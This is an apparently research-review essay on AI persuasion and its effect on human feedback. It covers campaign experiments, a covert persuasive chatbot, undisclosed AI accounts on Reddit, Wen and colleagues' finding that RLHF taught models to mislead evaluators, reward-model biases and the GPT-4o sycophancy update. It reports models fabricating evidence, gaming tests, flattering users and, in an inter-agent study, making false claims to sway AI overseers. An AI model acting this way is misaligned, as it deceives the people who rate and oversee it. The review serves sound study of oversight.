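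Quiz takers became harder to mislead with practice. Claude became less persuasive over the quiz, mostly when it argued for wrong answers. Its success rate with those fell by about 1.6 points with each question, or 14 points in all, while its success rate with right answers barely changed. DeepSeek's results were similar. People who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterward, instead of 72.6%.

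This exploratory comparison suggests where an advantage for true claims might come from. The quiz takers could spot the model's errors on questions they knew something about, and they then discounted its advice on others. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, who were discussing British policy, could check few claims from memory. Evaluators might therefore judge a model's answers better if they could already answer some of the questions, provided that a model that gets those questions wrong is also less reliable on the rest.

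## Small effects in politics and in the field: is there a ceiling?

Most of the experiments described so far paid people to sit through an argument. Political scientists who study real election campaigns usually find far smaller effects, often indistinguishable from zero. If people outside the laboratory are that hard to persuade, AI persuasion may also do little to distort their approval of AI outputs, but that depends on why the campaign effects are small.

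### Campaign contact and advertising

In a field experiment on campaigning, a campaign contacts a random selection of voters, and researchers compare their choices with those of voters it didn't contact. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 such experiments on American campaigns' mail, phone calls, door-to-door visits and ads, and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They then ran nine more experiments with a canvassing organization, which increased the evidence on personal contact about tenfold. The average effect in those experiments was also zero.

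The result does not mean that the two sides' efforts canceled out, because the experiments picked the contacted voters at random, and a rival campaign could not have aimed its replies at them without knowing who they were. Kalla and Broockman think that by election day most voters have already heard a campaign's messages and remembered what they care to. The candidates' party labels then decide how most people vote. Campaigns did persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where people can't choose by party label. They also seemed to persuade people they contacted many months before a general election, but those effects faded before anyone voted.

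Some campaigns did better than the average. Working America, the organization behind the nine new experiments, ran early trials to find out which voters responded to canvassing, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report in *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* that this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than choosing voters by polling, past experience and intuition.

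Campaign ads have small effects even on people known to have watched them. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments, run over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, that randomly assigned 34,000 Americans to watch campaign ads or a car insurance ad. The 49 campaign ads moved opinion of the candidate they targeted by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on the 0–100 scales of the AI experiments. Voting intentions shifted by 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance. It made little difference whether an ad attacked or promoted a candidate, who had paid for it, or which party the viewer supported. A later correction, *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, lists eight errors, none of which changes a conclusion.

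Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found a small effect on actual votes. They ran a field experiment with ads that appeared more than 1.1 million times and measured the Democratic share of the vote in the precincts they studied.

Such uniform results suggest a ceiling on how far any message can move people, however good it is. Professionals made all 49 of the 2016 ads, yet the effects of the best and the worst differed by little more than chance would produce. If the ceiling is real and applies to AI systems too, making them more capable will not make them much more persuasive.

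### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested whether AI persuasion works outside a survey by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

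Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. If attitudes roughly follow a bell curve, as they usually do, a randomly chosen person from the covert group would be further toward the chatbot's side than a randomly chosen user of the ordinary chatbot 51% of the time. For the open conversation, the figure would be 60%.

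If the three groups were equal in size, chance could shift a simple comparison between two of them by about 0.09 standard deviations in either direction. The covert arguments may therefore have had no effect, or an effect of up to about 0.12, which is a third of the effect of the open conversation.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This is reasonable for elections. It is harder to tell why the covert chatbot failed, because the two treatments differed in several ways. The covert arguments were hidden and appeared only if the topic came up, and people probably saw some of them weeks before the final survey.

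If the topic came up for only one user in ten, and the covert chatbot changed those users' views as much as an open conversation would have, the average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found. The average could be just as small if everyone saw the arguments repeatedly and dismissed them. The difference matters for human feedback because evaluators always read the answers they judge. They would be at risk if the chatbot is persuasive but the topic rarely comes up, and fairly safe if people see its arguments and dismiss them.

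### Receiving and accepting a message

The political scientist John Zaller distinguished these two steps in 1992. A person first has to receive a message, by encountering it and taking it in, and then has to accept it. The average effect on a population is roughly

average effect = share who receive the message × average shift among those who receive it

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied the distinction to chatbots. Their first experiment compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher, both arguing that undocumented immigrants should be allowed to pay in-state college tuition. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points. After accounting for the cost of reaching people, they estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional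 campaigning. They still did not consider chatbots a substantially greater threat than existing methods, because expanding traditional campaigning was much easier than getting large numbers of voters to talk to a chatbot.

Few voters seem to want to talk about politics with an AI. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections whose AI text messages got a reply from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. If every voter who replied had moved by 10 points, the average shift among targeted voters would have been 0.17 points. Only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about one in 300 targeted voters. *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese article about a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader.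 But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one.

Tadepalli also looked for AI persuasion in the midterm results and found no sign of it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, since polls are wrong for many reasons and viewers cannot talk with an AI-generated ad as they can with a chatbot. His clearer example is OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

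Poor reception cannot fully explain the small effects. More than 90% of the people who watched the 2016 campaign ads remembered seeing one, but they still barely changed their opinions. The table compares four effects on yes-or-no questions or vote choice. Two come from the benchmark in which Chen and colleagues tested newer models in August 2025.

| Persuasion attempt | Did people receive it? | Party label to guide them? | Effect |
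|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign contact before a general election | Some did | Yes | 0 pp |
| Presidential ads shown in a survey | Nearly all did | Yes | 0.7 pp |
| Short video on tuition for undocumented immigrants, shown in a survey | Nearly all did | No | 13.5 pp |
| AI conversation on the same question | Nearly all did | No | 20.3 pp |

The largest jump is between the presidential ads and the tuition video, even though people in both experiments received the message. Settled loyalties therefore seem to limit persuasion at least as much as poor reception does. The comparison is rough, because the years, samples and messages differ and immigration is not a neutral topic. But the AI conversations with voters described earlier fit the same pattern, with shifts of 2 to 3 points on Harris and Trump and 10 to 23 points on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs.

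### Has AI already passed the ceiling?

The small differences between the 2016 ads may only show the limits of the methods people had tried. Hackenburg and colleagues also found little variation among expert persuaders of the same class, but AI moved participants about twice as far as professional canvassers did. Chatbots tied with human persuasion in the experiments that Chen, Kalla and colleagues published in May 2025. Three months later, all four newer models Chen and colleagues tested did better than the tuition video.

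AI conversations can also affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that such conversations raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. Like the donations to Save the Children, these signatures make it less likely that participants were only being polite on a rating scale.

These replies are convincing for policy questions, petitions and donations, but weaker for general elections. AI shifted preferences in the American presidential race by 2 to 3 points, about twice the 1.2 points for the ads, but the effect was still small, and the participants had agreed to a conversation. How far people can move seems to depend more on the question than on the persuader. We can therefore infer little from a low ceiling on presidential preferences about how far an AI system could move someone who has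 never thought about whether a particular answer is right.

### A forum where people ask to be persuaded

One field experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to the author of any reply that changes their mind, even partly. For several months up to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post comments there without disclosing that an AI had written them. According to their draft, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments.

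The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. They objected that users had not consented, that the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments and that some accounts had invented identities, including that of a trauma counselor. After the backlash, the researchers decided not to publish, so the delta figures have never been peer reviewed. Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzes how the accounts presented identities, signaled authority and aligned themselves with the people they addressed.

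The comparison with human commenters is hard to interpret even if the figures are right. People on the forum choose which posts to answer, and many put little effort into their replies. The ratio does not show how the AI would have done against someone trying hard to win.

Still, the forum is an unusually close parallel to human feedback, because a delta is a form of approval. Posters give one when a text changes their mind, and nobody checks whether the new opinion is better than the old one. Training a reward model on deltas would teach it to predict persuasion directly.

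The forum also lacks most of the obstacles that campaigns face. Posters read the replies because they asked for them, and they are expected under the forum's rules to be open to changing their minds. They also see rival arguments from other repliers, but this apparently did not stop the AI accounts from earning deltas. Because the forum's users are self-selected, the result cannot show how persuadable people are in general, but it does suggest that AI persuasion can work outside a paid survey when people are willing to read.

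### The same obstacles for a paid evaluator

Campaigns struggle because few people come across their messages, and those who do often give them little attention or take in little of the content. Rival messages compete with theirs, and many voters have fixed loyalties. These obstacles affect paid evaluators differently.

Low exposure is no obstacle to persuading people who evaluate AI answers. Kalla's covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, but an evaluator's task is always about the answer on the screen. An employer can also make reading an argument a condition of payment, while a chatbot cannot force its users to listen to one. Users who click a thumbs-up are exposed too, since they asked the question themselves.

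Evaluators who are paid by the item have a reason to hurry, and inattention may leave them open to a shallower kind of persuasion, even though it protects voters. A voter who ignores a leaflet goes on supporting the same candidate. An evaluator who skims an answer still has to give a verdict, often with no earlier opinion to fall back on, so the verdict will depend on whatever a quick reading picks up, such as length, layout and a confident tone.

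Evaluators probably take in more of a text than voters do, because they have to judge it. They also judge it within minutes, whereas a campaign message has to keep its effect until election day, so the fading of persuasion protects evaluators much less.

Rival messages may help evaluators in some rating tasks. Kalla and Broockman cite research in which hearing both sides of a debate limits, and often eliminates, the effect of emphasizing one consideration. Two responses that disagree can work like this, since each may expose a weakness in the other. But if the same model wrote both, they may share an error that neither exposes. Someone who scores a single response sees no opposing case unless they look for one.

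Fixed loyalties matter least, because few evaluators are personally committed to a view on whether a contract summary is complete. Most rating tasks are therefore closer to an obscure ballot measure than to a presidential race. Political questions are an exception, and questions about the evaluator's own profession may be too.

Persuasion has small effects in general elections, where a party label can make everything else irrelevant. It should also have small effects on tasks where a single piece of evidence, such as a failed code test, can do the same.

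Reinforcement learning also resembles Working America's strategy of using experiments to find where canvassing works, which succeeded in some elections. Each batch of verdicts shows what earns approval, and training can adjust an answer's content, wording and style to match. The 2016 ads were finished before Coppock, Hill and Vavreck measured their effects, so the average effect of such ads is a poor guide to what a system can achieve when training keeps correcting it.

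### What the two readings imply for approvals

The covert and open effects in Kalla's experiment give a rough idea of how much it matters which one applies to evaluators. In the earlier example, half of all outputs are good, and evaluators approve 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Suppose persuasion makes every output look better by the same amount, which the table measures in standard deviations of the evaluators' impressions.

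| Size of the shift | True approval rate | False approval rate | Approved outputs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| 0.034 (covert chatbot) | 81% | 31% | 72% |
| 0.36 (open conversation) | 89% | 43% | 67% |

If only the bad outputs gained 0.36, the share of approved outputs that are good would fall to 65%. The table assumes that a shift in political attitudes translates into an equal shift in impressions of an answer, which may not hold. Under that assumption, a developer could safely ignore an effect as small as the covert chatbot's. With the open conversation's effect, approval would still be useful, but noticeably more of the approved outputs would be bad.

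There is a strong case that laboratory studies exaggerate AI's influence on elections. Tadepalli points out that participants volunteer for long, information-dense conversations, which suggests they do not hold their beliefs very strongly. Voters can delete AI messages they resent, but *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under enforced exposure and ignores whether people consider AI outreach legitimate.

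But the conditions that make these laboratory studies unrealistic for politics are normal for evaluators, who also sign up, are paid for their attention and often have no strong view on the question. Evaluators also expect to deal with an AI, so they have less reason to see its answers as an intrusion. The laboratory results are therefore a better starting point than the campaign results for thinking about evaluators who cannot check what they read. Neither setting matches a rating task, though, because participants report their own opinions instead of judging someone else's work.

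An ordinary user who asks a chatbot for tax advice reads the answer closely and may well approve it because it is convincing. If the answer also contains a slanted remark about economic policy, Kalla's result suggests that the remark will rarely change what the user thinks. Developers who train on live users' reactions therefore face less risk from such remarks than from persuasive answers to the questions users asked.

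## From changing attitudes to winning ratings

Persuasion experiments measure how far an argument changes people's opinions, while in rating tasks people judge the argument itself. Someone can admire an essay without changing their opinion, or give a thumbs-up to a reply that repeats what they already believe. A model's persuasive effect is therefore only a rough guide to how often people will approve its bad outputs.

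The table compares the usual form of each. The last column shows which way each difference should push, relative to participants in a persuasion experiment.

| Feature | Persuasion experiment | Rating task | Evaluators should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Their own opinion, often on a policy | Someone else's answer | Easier to sway, with no opinion to defend |
| Format | A typed conversation of about 10 minutes | Usually one finished text | Harder to sway |
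| The model's aim | To change minds, by instruction or training | To help, after training on approvals | Harder to sway at first, easier as training goes on |
| Outputs in view | One | One, or two side by side | Harder to sway when both are equally persuasive |
| Checking | Rarely possible | Often possible, with a source text or runnable code | Harder to sway, if they have time |
| Time and pay | A fixed sum for taking part | A few minutes per item, sometimes with a bonus for accuracy | Easier to sway when they hurry, harder when accuracy pays |
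| What counts as success | The opinion moves toward the model's side | Any favorable verdict | Easier to sway, because agreeing with them also works |

Only the difference in format has been measured well. In the *Science* experiments, conversations had an average effect of 9.4 points and a single message's effect was about three points smaller, so a finished text might have about two thirds of a conversation's effect.

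The model's aim probably matters less than it seems to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated conversations in which five models answered everyday questions from Reddit. Although the models weren't told to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies used at least one technique from a list of 40, and 69% appealed to logic. Among popular human comments on the same questions, 63% used a listed technique. The list includes giving reasons and offering encouragement, so a score near 100% doesn't indicate manipulation. But it does mean that ordinary answers already contain much of what works in persuasion experiments, where evidence and reasons did better than emotional techniques.

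Models also mislead with true statements when they have a reason to favor one side. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations the same six facts about a decision, three favorable and three unfavorable. The models wrote either a neutral summary or one for an institution with a goal, such as a university that wanted more students. When given a goal, they rarely left out more unfavorable facts than in the neutral summaries. Instead, they put the favorable facts earlier and described the evidence in more positive words, for example by turning a maximum cost of $8,900 into "just $8,900".

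Nobody has measured most of the other differences, and some would make the effect on ratings larger while others would make it smaller, so the table is not enough to predict its size.

### Training that raised approval and left correctness unchanged

Wen and colleagues published the best-known experiment on rating tasks in 2024, using models that were small even by the standards of the time. One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve puzzles. The researchers trained both with human-feedback methods and compared each with its earlier version.

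For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One predicted the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI systems. The other predicted people's judgments of arguments for this kind of question. There was too little human data on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and this crude reward matched their verdicts almost as well as two evaluators matched each other.

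35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Neither group knew which version had produced an output. The freelancers had three minutes, could read the full passage, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The students had ten minutes, could run the code, and earned up to $9. These conditions are generous compared with ordinary rating work.

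| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False approval rate, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, general preferences | 9.4 pp | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading questions, task-specific judgments | 6.0 pp | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 pp | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The false approval rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the two versions' rates are based on the same questions.

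Combining the increases in approvals and errors gives the number of extra approvals that went to wrong outputs. An evaluator makes an error by approving a wrong output or rejecting a right one. If the share of right outputs stays the same, the number of wrong outputs approved per 100 outputs rises by half the sum of the two increases. For programs, that is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or 14.4, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. For the reading questions with general preferences, 8.4 of the 9.4 extra approvals went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators approved 10.8 more wrong answers and 4.8 fewer right ones. If evaluators had only become more lenient, they would have approved more right outputs too, so they got worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

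Evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing, while the earlier version's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained version also stopped contradicting itself. In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote, whereas the earlier model's typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so laziness does not explain the result.

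When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The harm came from the reward, not from training itself.

### How much of the result survives criticism

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the code and reported serious flaws in the training. Their findings appear in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for ICLR, the machine learning conference that had published the original article. The program cut each story to a small fraction of its length before showing it to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, the remaining text was too short to settle the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never saw the story, only the question, the two options and the argument. Neither model could tell which answer was right, so a more convincing argument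 was the only way to earn more reward. Each trained model ended up choosing the same option, A or B, almost every time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on the reading questions with general preferences. They used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave it and the reward model the full story. Correctness rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, correctness stayed close to chance.

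The critics did not repeat the human evaluations, and they tested only one of the three settings. The programming experiment had milder versions of the same fault, with about a third of the puzzles cut short. A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, concedes that these faults probably do not explain most of the programming result.

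The LessWrong version also includes a reply from the original team. They point out that popular training software often shortens texts and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They add that they deliberately left the story out of the reward model's input, to imitate supervisors who have no time to read a long source. The second point is reasonable, but the article described the training as standard practice, so it should have mentioned this choice.

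The criticism undermines the claim that ordinary, well-run training makes models better at misleading evaluators, but the human results still stand. Evaluators who had the passage, a bonus for accuracy and a few minutes approved far more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. The flawed setup also resembles a real problem, since neither the model nor the reward model could tell which answer was correct. Developers avoid this when they train on school-level reading questions, but they may not be able to on open research questions or long agent tasks where the judge sees only a summary. The corrected experiment suggests that models learn to answer correctly when they can find the right answer and the reward model can recognize it. They are more likely to learn to persuade when either condition fails.

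### Reasons that help wrong answers more than right ones

An AI-written argument can change people's ratings even when nobody has trained the model to earn high ones. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this on 100 common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question they took the right answer and one wrong answer, and GPT-4o wrote a rationale for and a rationale against each. People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), with one or both rationales shown. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with ratings of the same answers without any rationale.

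The figures below are averages of the two question sets in the experiment.

| What evaluators saw | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Rationale in favor | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Rationale against | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Both rationales | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Arguing for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point, but arguing for a right answer lowered its rating by about a third of a point. The researchers suggest that an argument for something obvious makes people wonder why it needs one. A supporting argument cut the rating gap between right and wrong answers by nearly half, and showing both sides did little to restore it. The right answer would still usually win a paired choice, since its average rating stayed a full point higher.

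The fall in ratings of right answers is less certain than the rise for wrong ones. The ratings without rationales came from different people in an earlier study, so slightly stricter raters in the later study could explain the fall, but not the rise. Right answers also started near the top of the scale, where they had little room to rise.

Replacing people with AI judges would not have solved the problem. When seventeen language models rated the same answers, supporting rationales raised their ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice the effect on people. Unlike people, the models also rated right answers higher when they saw a supporting rationale, but by only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

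Early medical training does not seem to prevent this. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not help significantly compared with no explanation. Students who read misleading explanations were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so asking them how sure they were would not have exposed these errors.

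Marusich and colleagues found that extremely persuasive explanations won no more agreement than neutral ones, perhaps partly because explanations in every style had about the same length and reading level. If AI persuades mainly by supplying many claims, changing only the tone should have little effect. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to notice when the AI was unreliable. Evaluators in ordinary rating work seldom get this feedback.

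### Length, jargon and flattery

Some features of an answer can win ratings without persuading anyone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and asked reward models, AI graders and people to choose between the two versions. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

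People mostly weren't fooled by the exaggerated features, which on average had a weak negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) but a positive one with the choices of a strong reward model (0.36). The models disagreed with the human majority in 39% of comparisons, and the reward models did so in more than half of those on jargon and vagueness. They agreed with people most on list formatting, which people also like.

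The reward models had learned these preferences from human choices. In a sample of their training data, when only one of two responses was full of jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. That is close to an even split, and some of those responses may have been better in other ways. But the usual formula converts 54.4% into a score advantage of ln(0.544/0.456), or 0.18 points, for jargon. When two answers are otherwise equal, a reward model with this advantage always scores the one with jargon higher. Training then pushes the language model toward jargon, so a mild preference among evaluators can become a strong habit in the trained model. For list formatting, which people had chosen 65.5% of the time, the advantage is 0.64 points.

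This problem is different from persuading evaluators and easier to catch. If training fills answers with jargon that people dislike, their approval falls, and the developer can see that human verdicts and reward scores don't match. List formatting is harder to catch because both people and reward models favor it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the bias by further training the reward models on pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses, but disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. Developers also correct for length directly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this stage of training, subtracts a penalty proportional to length from the reward model's score. The penalty applies to useful detail as well as padding, so it works only if the developer sets it well.

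### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery did better in a real product than in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, where participants split about evenly between flattering and plain answers. Those participants were judging replies to somebody else's question, whereas ChatGPT users rate replies to their own. The GPT-4o update that added these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training made the model flatter users so noticeably that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

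Like the A/B tests, OpenAI's automatic tests of the model's behavior generally looked good and missed the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test before release measured it. Some expert testers felt uneasy, but mostly about a change in tone and style. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. The problem became clear over the weekend after release, as the company monitored early use and user feedback.

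OpenAI had reason to trust the thumbs ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence, because users also give one to replies that agree with them. Leniency produced the same asymmetry in the earlier calculations.

The flattering replies had little need to change anyone's mind because they reinforced feelings users already had. In a persuasion experiment, such a reply would score close to zero, or below zero if the model had been assigned to argue the opposite side. Testing GPT-4o's persuasiveness before release would therefore probably have missed the problem. This is the clearest known example of the difference between changing attitudes and winning ratings, and it means that a model with modest persuasive ability can still earn many approvals it does not deserve.

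The episode is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, published no approval figures, and did not report the effect of removing only the thumbs ratings. Chandna and colleagues nevertheless accept that optimizing for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people, and they distinguish such optimization from training on paid annotators' verdicts. OpenAI now says it will treat such behavior as a reason to block a release even when A/B tests look good.

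### Do more persuasive models win more undeserved approvals?

No published experiment appears to have measured both how much a set of models can change people's attitudes and how often people approve those models' wrong answers. The closest work shows that even identifying the persuasive models is hard.

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same 15 models, mostly using AI systems in place of human listeners and judges. Seven models came first on at least one test. The average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings. Among the five most advanced models, it was zero.

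Part of the disagreement comes from refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest argument and among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation, where it often declined to take part. In a test that asked models to defend a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its attempts. When it defended the claim, it convinced the AI listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models.

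Refusals protect evaluators only from claims that the model recognizes as false. Most wrong answers in a rating task are probably mistakes the model doesn't recognize, and it defends these as well as it defends its right answers. If so, their approval depends on the model's ability to argue rather than its willingness to deceive. More capable models usually make fewer mistakes but argue better, so evaluators can end up approving just as many wrong answers. Suppose one model is wrong on 20% of questions and evaluators approve 30% of its wrong answers, while a better model is wrong on 10% and evaluators approve 60%. With either model, evaluators approve wrong answers to 6% of all questions.

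*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports that telling one AI agent to persuade another raised approval rates in code review and the other oversight tasks tested. It found no clear ranking of models by persuasive skill. Although the instructions forbade fabrication, 57% of the persuasive exchanges contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of the ordinary ones. Nobody has run the same comparison with human evaluators.

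Such an experiment would do better to compare two versions of one model, with and without training to persuade, than to rely on comparing commercial models. Ordinary conversations should first confirm that the trained version shifts attitudes further. Commercial models would differ in accuracy, length and style as well as persuasiveness. With 15 of them, a rank correlation would have a standard error of about 0.27 by chance alone, so anything below about 0.5 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

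The researchers would then choose questions with known solutions, including many that the original model gets wrong, and have both versions defend the original model's answers. Using the original model's own mistakes avoids refusals and weak arguments. Evaluators would see explanations from one version or the other at random, with the same time limit, source texts and bonuses as in a normal rating task. If the persuasive version raised approval of wrong answers more than of right ones, it would be making evaluators worse at telling them apart. If it raised both by about as much as a lower threshold for approval would, evaluators would only have become more lenient. Another group could read explanations cut to equal length, to test whether the number of claims explains the difference.

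Detecting a rise in false approvals from 30% to 40% with 80% reliability would take about 350 ratings of wrong answers for each version, and somewhat more if the same people rate many answers. Adding as many ratings of right answers brings the total to about 1,400. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question, and at that rate the ratings would cost at most about $4,200.

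## How long persuasion lasts, and when to ask evaluators

An experiment like that would collect each rating within minutes, as developers usually do in training. Persuasion is strongest then. Most changes of opinion that researchers have tracked for weeks or months shrank considerably, so evaluators who rated an answer later might be less swayed by how well it was argued. How much a delay would help depends on what else evaluators forget in the meantime and whether they find out that the answer was wrong.

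### What remained after weeks and months

The 2024 conspiracy dialogues with GPT-4 Turbo had the most lasting effect, since participants' belief in their theories had not recovered two months later.

Shifts in political attitudes faded faster. For the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again one month after they had discussed British politics with GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the immediate effect remained for a first conversation and 42% for a second. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained after a month in the American voter dialogues. They take this as an answer to critics who suspected that the shifts were volatile and inconsequential. Bailey and Torres (2025) call shifts like these durable in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. But a third of 2 to 3 points is at most one point, slightly less than the immediate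 effect of a campaign ad.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back, and 2,782 people, about 69% of those who had discussed policy, rated the same positions again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers also gave its participants a new £1 and could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but people from the AI and human groups returned at similar rates, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain AI's remaining 1.5-point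 lead.

| Conversation | Time since | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories, with GPT-4 Turbo | 2 months | About all |
| British politics, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Harris or Trump, with AI | 1 month | About a third |
| British policy, with newer AI models | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| British policy, with human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 5%, possibly none |
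| Donations, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 months | None detectable |

Political persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly. If about 39% of an effect survived each month, less than 1% would remain after five months, but the observed figure is 14%. The curve is only a rough guide because this comparison mixes different models and issues. None of these studies measured what remains after an hour or a day, the delays easiest for a developer to use.

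### Why some changes of mind last

In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that people change their minds in two ways. Someone with the motivation and ability to think about an argument weighs its merits and forms their own thoughts about it. Someone who lacks either relies on cues, such as how many reasons there are or how expert the speaker sounds. Careful thought should produce more lasting change, because it gives the person more to recall than a cue does when the question comes up again.

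By this theory, AI's effects should fade faster than those of human persuaders, because its long, immediate replies give people less time to evaluate claims and think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues expected this but didn't find it. AI kept 14% of its original effect and humans kept 5%, but the true share could be anywhere from 3% to about a quarter for AI, and from zero to about a quarter for humans. The follow-up therefore can't establish whose persuasion lasts longer in proportion to its initial effect, but it doesn't support the idea that AI's is unusually shallow.

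Dialogues in which people do the thinking themselves fit the theory better. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a reflective conversation made people more willing to accept that their beliefs might be wrong. In this experiment with 400 participants, the effect was the same size 14 days later, though the margin of error allows for a loss of nearly half. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found effects after about two weeks, but only 47 people completed its follow-up. Two weeks is also too short to compare with the political studies, where much of the fading may have happened later.

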